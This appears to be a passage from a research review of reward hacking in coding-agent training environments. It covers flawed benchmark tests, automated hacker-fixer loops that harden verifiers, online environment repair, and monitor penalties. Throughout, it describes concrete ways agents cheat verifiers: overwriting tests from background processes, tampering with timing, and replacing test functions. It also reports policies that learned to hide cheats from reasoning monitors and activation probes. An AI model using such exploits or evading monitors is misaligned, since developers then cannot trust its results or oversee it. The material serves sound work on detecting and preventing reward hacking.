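Tests that reject correct work also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter missing from the task description, which the model's reasoning shows it recalled from the project's release notes. During training, such a test would reward recall over solving the task from its description.

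OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigating agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Panels of five engineers marked 249 tasks as broken (34.1%).

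Most of the reported categories cover correct work that fails, but one covers tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this category as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low. An audit that looks for tasks models keep failing is good at finding unfair tests, but it can miss tests that accept bad work, because those tasks look solved until someone examines the passing solutions.

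### Why stricter tests reject more correct work

When a wrong program passes, the obvious fix is to add tests. In the gcd task, correct tests never reject a correct program, because the instruction fixes a single right answer for every input. Most software tasks leave some choices open, such as the wording of an error message, but a test has to accept some choices and reject others, so adding tests can make correct programs fail.

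*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three nested sets of behaviour. The smallest is what the tests check, and the next is what the instruction requires. The largest is everything the reference solution does, including choices that its programmer happened to make. Wrong solutions can pass when the instruction requires behaviour that the tests don't check. A new test that checks behaviour found only in the largest set penalises correct solutions for differing from the reference. Yao and colleagues assume that the original tests never demand more than the instruction does. OpenAI's audits show that they often do, so the tests being tightened are frequently too loose in one place and too strict in another.

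*SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of more than 82,000 candidate patches, measures the trade-off between rejecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones. It scores tests written by coding agents on both. The configuration that rejected the most wrong patches (88.6%) accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones.

These rates would be especially harmful on hard tasks. Suppose these tests did all the grading and 6% of attempts were correct, which is the upper limit of the hard group in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 30 of the 60 correct ones would pass, along with about 107 of the 940 wrong ones, so nearly four out of five rewards would go to wrong programs. A real environment would normally keep its original tests too, which would catch some of the 107 wrong programs but would not recover the 30 correct ones that the new tests rejected.

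The GRPO table from the first section shows how adding a test can make the training signal worse. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, three of them correct and one wrong, so each of the four gets an advantage of +1.00. An engineer then adds a test that the wrong program still passes but that rejects two of the correct ones over a detail the task didn't specify. The wrong program's advantage rises to +1.73, and the two rejected solutions now get −0.58 each.

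Yao and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they audited 4,487 successful attempts by recent models on five benchmarks. For each attempt, an auditing agent listed the requirements in the instruction and looked for one that the attempt might violate. It then wrote a test for that requirement, which counted only if the reference solution passed and the attempt failed. A second agent, told to judge by the task description rather than the reference solution, discarded tests for anything the description didn't require. The audit rejected 34.4% of the successes overall, with 7.6% rejected on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks with tests written from scratch to avoid this problem.

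A reduced version of the method audited only a few attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. It rejected 1,863 attempts on three of the benchmarks, but the individual audits had confirmed only about half of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions, because a test that is fair to the attempt that prompted it can be unfair to one based on a different reading of the same sentence. A training environment works like this reduced version, because a test added to it applies to every later attempt.

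Careful auditors can disagree widely about what an instruction requires. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the five best models with public results on a later release of DeepSWE. About 40% gave a different answer from the reference on some requirement stated in the instruction, which is close to TestJack's rejection rate of 43.5%. Two models screened these differences, and a stricter model review then confirmed errors in only 12 patches (0.9%). Rajan calls this a lower bound, and the two audits looked at different attempts, but much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% probably comes from how strictly each audit applied the instructions.

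### Repairs that help

Running every new test on the reference solution before using it catches many bad repairs with little effort. In Rajan's repair experiment, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct solution. The faults were ordinary programming errors, such as importing a module the wrong way or asserting the opposite of a function's documented behavior. In an environment, these tests would have rejected correct solutions.

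A test must also fail on the wrong patch it is meant to block, and reading the test is not enough to confirm that it does. Rajan had a model judge whether new tests would block particular exploits, then ran the tests to check. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be settled this way, 31 were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference solution, and in 16 it passed on both the reference and the wrong patch. Without the check on the reference, the model judged 7 of 8 hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Checking the reference first raised the confirmed number only to two, though a pipeline fault had aimed most of those tests at the wrong exploits. Version 3 runs the tests for both checks, and 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data now have a test that rejects them and accepts the reference.

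Boundary tests use inputs on which a shortcut is likely to fail, such as a composite number of the form 2^k − 1 in the gcd task. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a model proposes inputs that the instruction allows, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The model never has to work out the right answer itself, which removes one common source of faulty tests. The model added 154 such checks across the 30 tasks it repaired.

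Before adding tests, someone has to notice that a task needs them. Lu and colleagues find such tasks by comparing solutions that have all passed the existing tests. A model generates five new inputs from the instruction alone, and each program runs on all five. If one program returns 1 for a = 15 and another returns 5, at least one is wrong, and that input can be turned into a test. When the researchers relied only on detectors for tampering, the system added tests once during training and the rate of wrong passes stayed at 22.2%. With the comparison, it added tests 88 times and the rate fell to 2.1%, although the model writing the tests was equally capable in both runs. The policy's success rate on new tasks hardly changed, at 13.7% without the comparison and 13.9% with it.

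The comparison cannot detect a mistake that all the passing programs share, and a shared mistake becomes more likely as the policy uses a shortcut more often. Lu and colleagues partly cover this case by also checking unanimous answers against the instruction. When an instruction allows several outputs, programs can disagree without any of them being wrong.

Another way to find loose checks is to corrupt a correct answer and see whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran them through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when the other values were missing. The method needs no language model and found faults that an attacking agent had missed.

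None of these checks shows that a *different* correct solution would pass. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, when they repaired the benchmark that OpenAI had criticised. If the hidden tests required something the instruction left out, an engineer added it to the instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new text, and the repair counted only if that solution passed. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours in total, or about 33 minutes per task in the benchmark.

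The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. It repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements and discarded 22, but it repaired only one of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests and discarded the rest, because the engineers did not write new tests. When Rajan later attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, 23 still accepted a wrong solution, and another 35 had a passing patch that the checks could not classify.

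For each of the 23, Rajan wrote a test that rejects the wrong solution and accepts the reference. It is harder to establish whether such tests accept other people's correct solutions. Similar tests for eight DeepSWE tasks rejected 31 of the 437 passing patches from public results. Twelve of those were the confirmed wrong patches that had prompted the tests, and nobody has reviewed the other 19.

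## Automated attack and repair before training

The repairs described so far each begin with a wrong solution that somebody has already found. A laboratory also has to find the cheats, preferably before its policy does. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, give the whole job to language models. One model attacks a verifier, a second patches it, and a third checks that honest work still passes. (Ziqian Zhong was also the first author of *ImpossibleBench*.)

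### The hacker-fixer loop

Before the loop starts, the solver attempts the unmodified task up to four times, and the researchers drop the task if every attempt fails. Each iteration of the loop has three steps.

1. Attack. The hacker gets the task's instruction and an order to earn full reward without doing the work. It has up to three tries and sees summaries of its earlier failures in that iteration. If all three fail, the loop declares the task robust and stops.
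2. Repair. The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier and its setup. It cannot change the instruction or the reference solution. If it thinks the attack was really an honest solution, it can mark it as one, and three such verdicts in a row end the loop.
3. Validation. The solver makes one honest attempt at the patched task. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

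The next attack targets the patched verifier, because a task often has several holes. For example, one task asked for a virtual display with three screen sizes. Attackers passed it in three separate ways, using fake packages, a fake process, or a fake version of the program that reports the sizes. Patching any one of these holes would have left the other two open.

In the June 2026 experiments, Google's Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer for up to ten rounds of attack. The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers against two stronger attackers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They gave Flash two advantages to compensate for being the weaker model.

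The hacker could read, but not change, the source code of the verifier that would score it, whereas a policy in training normally sees only the instruction and the workspace. On one KernelBench task, the score was the reference's running time divided by the kernel's, so slowing down the reference worked as well as speeding up the kernel. The hacker used this to obtain a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without the source used this trick, although an attacker could in principle work it out from the scoring formula. The researchers withdraw the source for the last rounds to check that the result also holds under realistic conditions.

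The other advantage was a shared pool of fixes. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same scoring program, so a hole in it affects every task. Fixers working on different tasks add their general repairs to the pool, and when new ones arrive, the other tasks skip an attack and merge them. No task may skip two attacks in a row, so that each keeps contributing its own discoveries. The pool collected 171 changes from 45 of the 100 tasks. The final verifier for task 001, a matrix multiplication, used repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

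### From 62% to 0%, and from 50% to 39%

To test the KernelBench repairs, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro try each of them about nine times on task 001. They counted an attack as successful if it earned a reported speedup of at least 12 times. The repairs cut the success rate of these hinted attacks from 62% to 0%. For attacks without hints, the rate fell from 76% to 0% with Gemini and from 61% to 0% with Opus 4.7. When the repairs were made without the pool or source access, 52% of Gemini's hinted attacks still worked, compared with 6% with the pool alone and 2% with source access alone.

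The researchers generated the attacking programs once and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because the attackers never see the verifier or learn their scores. A policy in training learns its score after every attempt, so the result of zero doesn't apply to an attacker that adapts.

The loop also needed a correction before its KernelBench result was usable. To save time, the researchers used the fixed reference solution as the solver. The reference never calls the standard function for loading custom GPU code, so the fixer could block that function without failing validation. As a result, the final verifier rejected every honest attempt by both stronger models. In one round a fixer identified the fault and narrowed the patch, but later merges from the pool overwrote its correction. After the loop ended, the researchers showed Gemini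 3 Flash one honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. Honest success rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus 4.7, and attack success stayed at zero. Loosening a verifier this way isn't always safe. The same relaxation, applied to the version from the fifth iteration, raised Gemini's hinted success from 5% to 41%.

Terminal Bench is a benchmark of varied tasks that agents carry out at a command line, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Its tasks have less scoring code in common than KernelBench's, and the loop did worse on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on 77 tasks were:

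| Type of attempt | Passes before hardening | Passes after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a documented exploit as a hint | 50% | 39% |
| Attack without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempt | 76% | 65% |

All eight documented exploits hijack something the verifier depends on, such as a program it calls. The agent and the tests shared a container and had the same permissions by default, so patching the test script often didn't help. The most successful exploit, which leaves a process running in the background to overwrite the tests, worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% after. The researchers defend the loop by noting that people discovered these exploits and that agents had not used them on their own.

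The hacker's access to the verifier's source code mattered more here than the pool. Without that access, hardening raised the success rate of the documented exploits from 43% to 51%, not counting solutions that a judging model deemed honest. The researchers' explanation is that the hacker never tried attacks of this kind, so the fixer didn't defend against them, and its patches added scripts that the attacks could exploit.

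The drop in honest success came from overly strict tests like those described in the previous section. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer began comparing the program's gradients with those of the reference. This stopped attackers from faking convergence, but it also rejected honest solutions that had added regularisation. No change to the verifier could have fixed one task, which asked the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, because the result looks the same as ordinary deletion from inside the container.

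### Separating the verifier before the first attack

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, which several of the same researchers published in October 2026, starts by automatically moving the verifier into its own container. The system runs the reference solution in a throwaway container, records which files change, and uses that record to list the files the verifier will receive. This first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory. The fixer can later shorten it, and can also patch the verifier and the agent's workspace.

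The October version also validates patches more strictly. A reviewing model rejects any patch that weakens or hides the tests. Every honest solution saved so far must still pass. Then a new solver, with no hints, must complete the task from its original instruction. In a task that asked for an image classifier, a patch shortened the file list. All 11 saved solutions passed, but the new solver's program relied on a file that the list left out, so the loop rejected the patch. The fixer then restored the file and kept the rest of its repair.

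GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks over as many as 15 iterations. Three stronger models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then attacked the results, with three attempts per task in each condition. An attack counted only if it earned full reward and Sol judged that it was a hack. These are the percentages of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded:

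| Version of the tasks | Honest | Attack, no hints | Attack, documented exploits | Attack, source visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separated (iteration 0) | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Iteration 2 | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| Iteration 5 | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| Iteration 10 | 91.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 |
| Iteration 15 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

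Separation alone accounts for most of the improvement against attackers that can't read the verifier. It barely helps against attackers that can, and the improvement in the last column comes almost entirely from the loop. More than half of that improvement came in the first two iterations. The last five iterations lowered the rate by only four points, and even at that pace, reaching zero would take about 80 more.

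The remaining successes are concentrated in a few tasks. Opus 5 succeeded without hints at least once on 17.6% of the tasks, and its overall success rate of 12.1% means that about two thirds of its attempts on those tasks worked. The loop therefore tends to either fix a task completely or leave it exploitable. That could be useful to a laboratory, which can discard the exploitable tasks, but Luna missed many of these holes and only a stronger model found them.

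The other two attackers show the same pattern. With the source visible, Sol's success rate fell from 82.4% to 49.3% and Gemini's from 83.3% to 40.2%.

One task, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why repeated attacks find more than a single round. After separation, the agent's own tests could still replace the real ones, so the fixer restricted which files crossed over and added its own tests. The hacker then disabled the comparison function those tests used. The fixer wrote a replacement, the hacker overwrote it, and the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests. In later attacks, the hacker invented answers for the known cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. Opus 5 could see the source but failed in all three attempts to hack the final version.

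The researchers compared the full loop with a one-off repair, in which the fixer saw up to 15 successful attacks on the separated version and patched them all at once. With the same validation, 83.3% of Opus 5's source-aware attempts still succeeded after the one-off repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The one-off repair cost about a sixth as much in model calls, so some of the gap may reflect its smaller budget.

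### Which parts of the loop matter

The October researchers also ran the loop with each part removed in turn. The table again shows the percentage of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on the final versions.

| Configuration | Honest | Attack, no hints | Attack, documented exploits | Attack, source visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| No separation | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
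| Hacker cannot read the source | 93.8 | 25.8 | 15.7 | 91.2 |
| File list cannot change | 93.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 86.6 |
| No validation | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

Without separation, documented exploits still work 82% of the time after 15 iterations of patching. This supports the obvious explanation for the weak Terminal Bench result in June, which is that the fixer was trying to protect tests in a container the agent already controlled.

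A hacker that can't read the source adds surprisingly little. It leaves an unhinted rate of 25.8%, only about four points below the rate separation achieves before the loop starts. Luna seems to run out of new attacks quickly when it has to guess how the verifier works.

The configuration without validation has the lowest attack rates in the table, partly because it rejects honest work. Honest success falls by 20 points, mostly within two iterations. By the GRPO arithmetic given earlier, such a verifier could easily be worse for training than the one it replaced. Removing just one of the three checks lowered honest success by at most 3.6 points, so the checks evidently catch many of the same bad patches.

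### Why KernelBench gives both 0% and 81.1%

The October study also hardened 53 KernelBench tasks, this time with GPT-5.6 Terra as hacker and fixer. Opus 5's hacking success rate fell to 0% both when it had no hints and when it was given documented exploits. When it could read the verifier's source, it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts, down from 98.1% on the original tasks.

This is consistent with the June result, because the attackers behind June's 0% couldn't read the source either. A zero in that condition means that the attackers found no working exploit. It doesn't mean that none existed, and with the source Opus 5 found at least one in 88.7% of the October tasks. (The two studies also used different attacking models, thresholds and numbers of tasks, so their figures don't measure progress between June and October.)

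KernelBench is hard to protect because the verifier has to run the submitted code to time it. In a task that asked for a faster way to average a large array, early attacks tampered with the stored reference results or with the reference program. After the fixer blocked those attacks, the hacker returned correct results while the verifier checked them and worthless ones while it measured speed. When the verifier began checking the timed results too, the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then changed the verifier to use fresh inputs for every timed run. Three more attacks failed, and the task was marked robust. Opus 5 later got past the verifier by moving the calculation to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it.

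The rates for attackers without the source better reflect training, where the policy normally can't read the verifier, but I would be wary of relying on them.

A policy makes far more than three attempts per task and learns from the score of each, so it may find by trial and error the holes that Opus 5 found by reading the source. The source-aware rates are therefore a better guide to how many holes remain.

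### How many environments have holes

The two loop studies describe the same audit of five collections of terminal tasks but report different totals. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) tried to cheat without seeing the verifiers, and a judging model identified 3,632 successful hacks. The researchers checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no false alarms. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), the data set that contains these hacks, gives a third total.

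| Source | Tasks audited | Hackable environments | Hackable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (June) | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 of 89 |
| *Terminal Wrench* (April) | | 331 | |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October) | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 of 89 |

The number of audited tasks probably differs because some tasks appear in more than one collection and the larger total counts them twice. Double counting doesn't explain the difference in the number of hackable environments. Both loop studies attribute 238 of them to SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, so the whole increase comes from the Terminal Bench family, which rises from 85 to 171. Both studies report removing duplicates, but neither explains the change. Without an explanation, the hackable share of Terminal Bench 2.0 could be 15% or 53%. The benchmark's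 maintainers have since revised 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1 after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

All these totals depend on a model's ability to recognise a hack. *Terminal Wrench* tested this by having a model score how suspicious each attempt looked. The model gave a random hack a higher score than a random honest attempt 97% of the time when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 92% of the time when it could not.

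*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit from UC Berkeley, found much more widespread problems. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for eight classes of flaw and write an exploit. The agent can study the source, but the exploit may use only information and actions available in a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them, including Terminal Bench, without solving a task. The exploits in *Terminal Wrench* are specific to individual tasks, whereas BenchJack's highest scores came from flaws in the scoring system that tasks share, and one such flaw can make every task in a benchmark exploitable.

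Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench were still wide open. The researchers blame designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment, and write that such flaws are "design choices to be undone". This agrees with the October finding about separation. (The evidence isn't wholly independent, as both loop studies took some of their documented Terminal Bench exploits from an earlier report by the Berkeley group.)

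On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. The share fell to zero on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and on OSWorld, which tests them on desktop software. These zeros are limited evidence that the repairs worked. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching, so no stronger attacker tested the result, and the main results don't include success rates for honest solutions on the patched versions.

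The Berkeley team also published a checklist of 30 questions for people who build benchmarks. One check is to submit an empty answer to every task and investigate any task where it scores above zero. This takes almost no effort and would suit training environments too.

### From benchmarks to training sets

SETA is the closest of the October collections to what laboratories train on, because software generated its tasks in bulk. Luna repaired 155 of these tasks, but less effectively than it repaired Terminal Bench. Opus 5's hacking success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without hints, and from 98.9% to 74.2% with the source visible. Honest success also fell, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini. Across all three collections, Opus 5 could hack 295 tasks without hints before hardening, and 201 of those withstood three attempts afterward.

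The loop is cheap enough to use at scale. The recorded model calls cost $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. At the SETA price, a million environments would cost about $1.7 million, plus compute and some model calls that the researchers didn't record. Paying engineers for half an hour per task, as the repair of SWE-bench Pro required, would cost many times more. Terminal Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the loop for auditing, and Xiaomi has used an attacking agent on its own training environments.

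Neither study of the attack-and-repair loop trained a policy on the hardened tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* lists this as future work. Its attack rates may overstate how often a policy in training would begin to cheat, because the attacking models were told to cheat. But those models had fixed weights, so they could not improve from one task to the next as a policy in training can.

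Zhong and colleagues suggest that the loop should work well for training if the hacker and the policy are the same kind of model, because each is likely to miss the exploits that the other misses. This is plausible at the start of a run, but once the known exploits no longer yield reward, training can reinforce only the ones the hacker missed. Each update also makes the policy a little less like the hacker.

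## Repairing environments during training, compared with penalising cheating

Even hardened environments can contain loopholes that the policy finds only during training, so developers also have to deal with cheating during a run. Some repair the environments by hand. In early runs of *Maco-RL* (2026), a project that trains agents on a mix of tasks, models copied existing implementations from the workspace or recovered fixes from the Git history. The developers deleted those implementations and the history that revealed the fixes, and protected the test files. Lu and colleagues automated this kind of repair, so that environments change while the policy trains on them, and compared it with penalties and filters.

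### Three places to intervene

When a detector catches a cheat, developers can change the reward, the training data or the environment. We can compare these options using the earlier example, in which seven honest attempts at a hard task fail and one cheat passes, receiving an advantage of +2.65.

Changing the reward usually means giving the cheat a score of 0. All eight attempts in the group then have the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a gentler version that shrinks the learning signal from attempts that look like cheats.

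Changing the data means leaving out either the cheating attempt or the whole task. If only the attempt is left out, the group again consists of equal failures. Leaving out the task removes it from the rest of the run, so the policy can't learn from it later.

Repairing the environment doesn't change the current update, so the cheat keeps its reward and training reinforces it once more. After the patch takes effect, the same cheat fails. The other two options leave the flaw in place, so the detector has to catch every later cheat, and each one it misses earns full reward.

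All three options need information that the verifier cannot supply. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a record of tasks, attempts and verifier scores cannot show which passing attempts are wrong. Suppose every accepted solution is correct in one case, and some are wrong in another. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same kind of record, and no analysis of the record can distinguish them. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work and that nobody has other evidence about correctness. Developers normally have some other evidence, such as a reference solution, a log of file accesses or a stricter test that is too slow to run every time, and the quality of that evidence limits how well any defence against cheating can work.

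### How online repair works

In the Tencent system, the policy attempts a batch of tasks, the current verifiers score the attempts, and GRPO uses the scores unchanged. Separately, detectors examine the attempts that passed. They look for four kinds of evidence:

- changes to the tests or to the code that runs them
- reads of stored data or unusual settings while the tests run
- interference with the way the tests compare results or finish
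- a different result when the same program runs again in a clean sandbox

For tasks with too few tests, a fifth detector makes the comparison between passing programs that exposed the faulty gcd program.

When a detector finds something, a second model, Qwen3-32B, receives the environment, the suspicious code and the evidence. It proposes a patch using seven kinds of edit, such as locking the tests, moving exposed answers out of reach or adding boundary tests. It has up to three tries to get a patch through three gates:

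1. The instruction, the function signatures and the existing scored checks must be intact.
2. Every attempt that triggered the repair must now fail.
3. The reference solution must still pass, and so must earlier solutions that raised no alarm.

The second and third gates also protect the environment from false alarms. If the detectors flag an honest solution, a patch would have to make that solution fail while the reference solution passes, which is impossible if the tests treat all correct solutions alike. In two of the runs, false alarms started 448 repair jobs, and the gates rejected every resulting patch. But the assumption that tests treat correct solutions alike holds better for programming puzzles, where each input has a definite answer, than for ordinary software. If an instruction leaves a detail open, a patch could reject a flagged honest solution because of that detail and still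 accept the reference.

A successful patch can spread. The system tries structural changes, such as locking a test file, on similar environments, where they have to pass the first and third gates. (The second gate doesn't apply, because nobody has yet cheated there.)

Leaving the reward unchanged removes one incentive to hide cheating. Split an attempt into the code that runs, x, and the text around it, t, which includes the model's reasoning and its comments. The reward R(x) depends only on the code. For a given x, the average push on the choice of text is

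Σ R(x) ∇π(t | x) = R(x) ∇ Σ π(t | x) = R(x) ∇1 = 0

Here π(t | x) is the probability that the model writes text t with code x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and the sum covers all possible texts. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A cheat with a candid explanation therefore earns the same reward as the same cheat with a misleading one. If a monitor reads the text and cancels the reward when it raises an alarm, the reward becomes R(x)(1 − M), where M is 1 if there is an alarm and 0 otherwise. The average push is then −R(x) ∇E[M], which favours any text that raises fewer alarms.

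This result covers only the reward at the current step. If candid explanations led to faster repairs, a candid policy would lose its cheats sooner, so Lu and colleagues use only execution evidence to trigger repairs. The method removes the pressure to disguise the explanation, but training can still favour cheats that leave no trace the detectors recognise, because those cheats keep earning reward.

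### What the Tencent experiment found

The tasks came from CATCH, a testbed for reward hacking in coding that Shouli Wang and colleagues published in 2026. Lu and colleagues report that Wang's team found that penalising suspicious reasoning stopped working partway through training, and that two methods that restrain the policy's updates made the policy worse at coding. CATCH's repositories all have the same layout, so one patch would have secured every one. The Tencent team therefore rebuilt the tasks as eight families of 32, each with a different weakness.

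The researchers first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen3-4B, on 8,000 honest and 3,000 cheating examples from CATCH. Each run then had 160 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per step, so each task came up about ten times. Afterwards, they gave each policy eight attempts at each of 120 held-out tasks whose loopholes were still open. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that solve a task honestly, and Pass@8 is the share of tasks with at least one honest solution in eight attempts. All figures are percentages.

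| Defence | Hacking, average over training | Hacking on held-out tasks | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 83.0 | 9.5 | 21.7 |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6 | 86.9 | 11.6 | 24.2 |
| Penalty, monitor reads code only | 0.25 | 0 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| Penalty, execution detectors | 0.14 | 0 | 16.0 | 38.3 |
| Flagged tasks dropped | 44.6 | 89.4 | 9.6 | 21.7 |
| Flagged attempts dropped | 0.23 | 0.1 | 18.0 | 40.0 |
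| Repair before training, task by task | 37.2 | 84.7 | 10.3 | 20.8 |
| Repair before training, spread to similar tasks | 0.05 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 41.7 |
| Online repair, task by task | 0.30 | 0.2 | 19.0 | 44.2 |
| Online repair, spread to similar tasks | 0.06 | 0 | 19.7 | 46.7 |

In the paper's headline comparison, between the first and last rows, hacking falls from 36.9% to 0.06% and Pass@8 more than doubles. But several simpler defences also nearly eliminated hacking. In 40,960 attempts, the penalty that used the same execution detectors let through about 57 hacks, online repair let through about 25, and the one-off repair before training let through 19.

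The training column also makes repair look slightly better than it is. A cheat counts only if it passes, so closing a hole lowers the figure even if the policy keeps trying. The held-out column is a fairer test because the holes there were open, and five of the defences held the hacking rate to 0.2% or less. The researchers also tested the policies on 64 tasks with two loopholes that had not appeared in fine-tuning or training. The policies trained with online repair from the start never cheated on these tasks, and neither did those trained with the two penalties that had worked. If training prevents the habit of cheating, the benefit seems to carry over to new loopholes, whichever method is used.

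Online repair therefore improves on these alternatives mainly in honest performance, and even that advantage is uncertain. It solved 56 of the 120 tasks (a Pass@8 of 46.7%), compared with 46 for the execution-based penalty and 50 for the spread repair before training. The first difference is statistically significant. The researchers don't report a test of the second, and the two kinds of repair are almost level on Pass@1, at 19.7% and 19.3%. Every run used the same random seed, so the significance tests don't measure how much results would vary between repeated runs. When the researchers delayed each patch by 50 steps, hacking stayed below 0.4% but Pass@8 fell to 39.2%. Either prompt repair helps honest learning in some way other than by preventing hacking, or differences of this size can arise between runs by chance.

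The penalties and filters do have plausible drawbacks. The execution-based penalty gave zero to correct but slow programs that ran out of time in the clean sandbox. It punished more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. The monitor that read only code wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. Dropping flagged attempts left equal scores within 18.2% of the groups, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

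Dropping whole tasks was much worse. By step 55 the system had removed 251 of the 256 tasks, partly because one false alarm is enough to remove a task. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of valid solutions and all 16 attempts at a task are valid, the task has a 28% chance (1 − 0.98^16) of being removed on that visit.

Task-by-task repair before training failed because it fixed only 9 of the 256 environments. The search for holes used the initial policy, which had not yet learned most of the cheats that emerged later. Applying six repairs to similar tasks secured 192 environments, in six of the eight families. The other 64 remained exploitable throughout the run, but hacking never became common. Lu and colleagues suggest that cheating must earn reward in enough of the environments before it can spread. If so, a laboratory may not have to close every hole, although the run lasted only 160 steps,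 which is a short test.

How well repairs would spread in a real training set is uncertain. Repairs were easy to copy within each family because all 32 tasks had the same weakness. A version without family labels matched environments by their file permissions and test structure and did about as well (0.03% hacking, 45.8% Pass@8), but ordinary repositories differ from one another much more than these environments did. Compute is less of a concern, as the repairs took about half a GPU-hour in a run that used more than 100.

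The 3,000 cheating examples also limit what the result shows. A small share of such examples can be enough to make a model cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions to arithmetic puzzles, 1.2% of which were cheats, and then applied reinforcement learning. Several models that had not cheated without the fine-tuning cheated with it, and one reached a cheating rate of over 96%. In the Tencent mixture, 27% of the examples were cheats. The Tencent experiment is therefore a better test of whether repair stops known kinds of cheating from spreading than of whether it keeps up with a policy that finds new ones.

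### When penalties fail

Penalising a model for intentions it reveals in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide them and keep cheating. In the Tencent run with such a penalty, the monitor eventually caught fewer than 1% of the hacks. But the two other penalties in that study worked, which leaves open why some penalties work and others fail.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using ten runs per condition instead of one. They trained Qwen3-4B without visible reasoning on programming problems whose grader had a single known flaw, which let the model replace the test function with its own. The model learned to cheat without examples, and without a monitor, all the runs on the standard problems ended in reward hacking.

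The researchers tried two kinds of monitor. The judge was a larger language model that read the answer, and the probe was a small classifier that read the policy's internal activations. When they subtracted a penalty for each alarm, most runs still ended in hacking. A policy trained against the judge learned to surround its cheats with reassuring material, and the share of cheats with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. When trained against the probe, the policy first found cheats that the probe already missed, and later its internal representations changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

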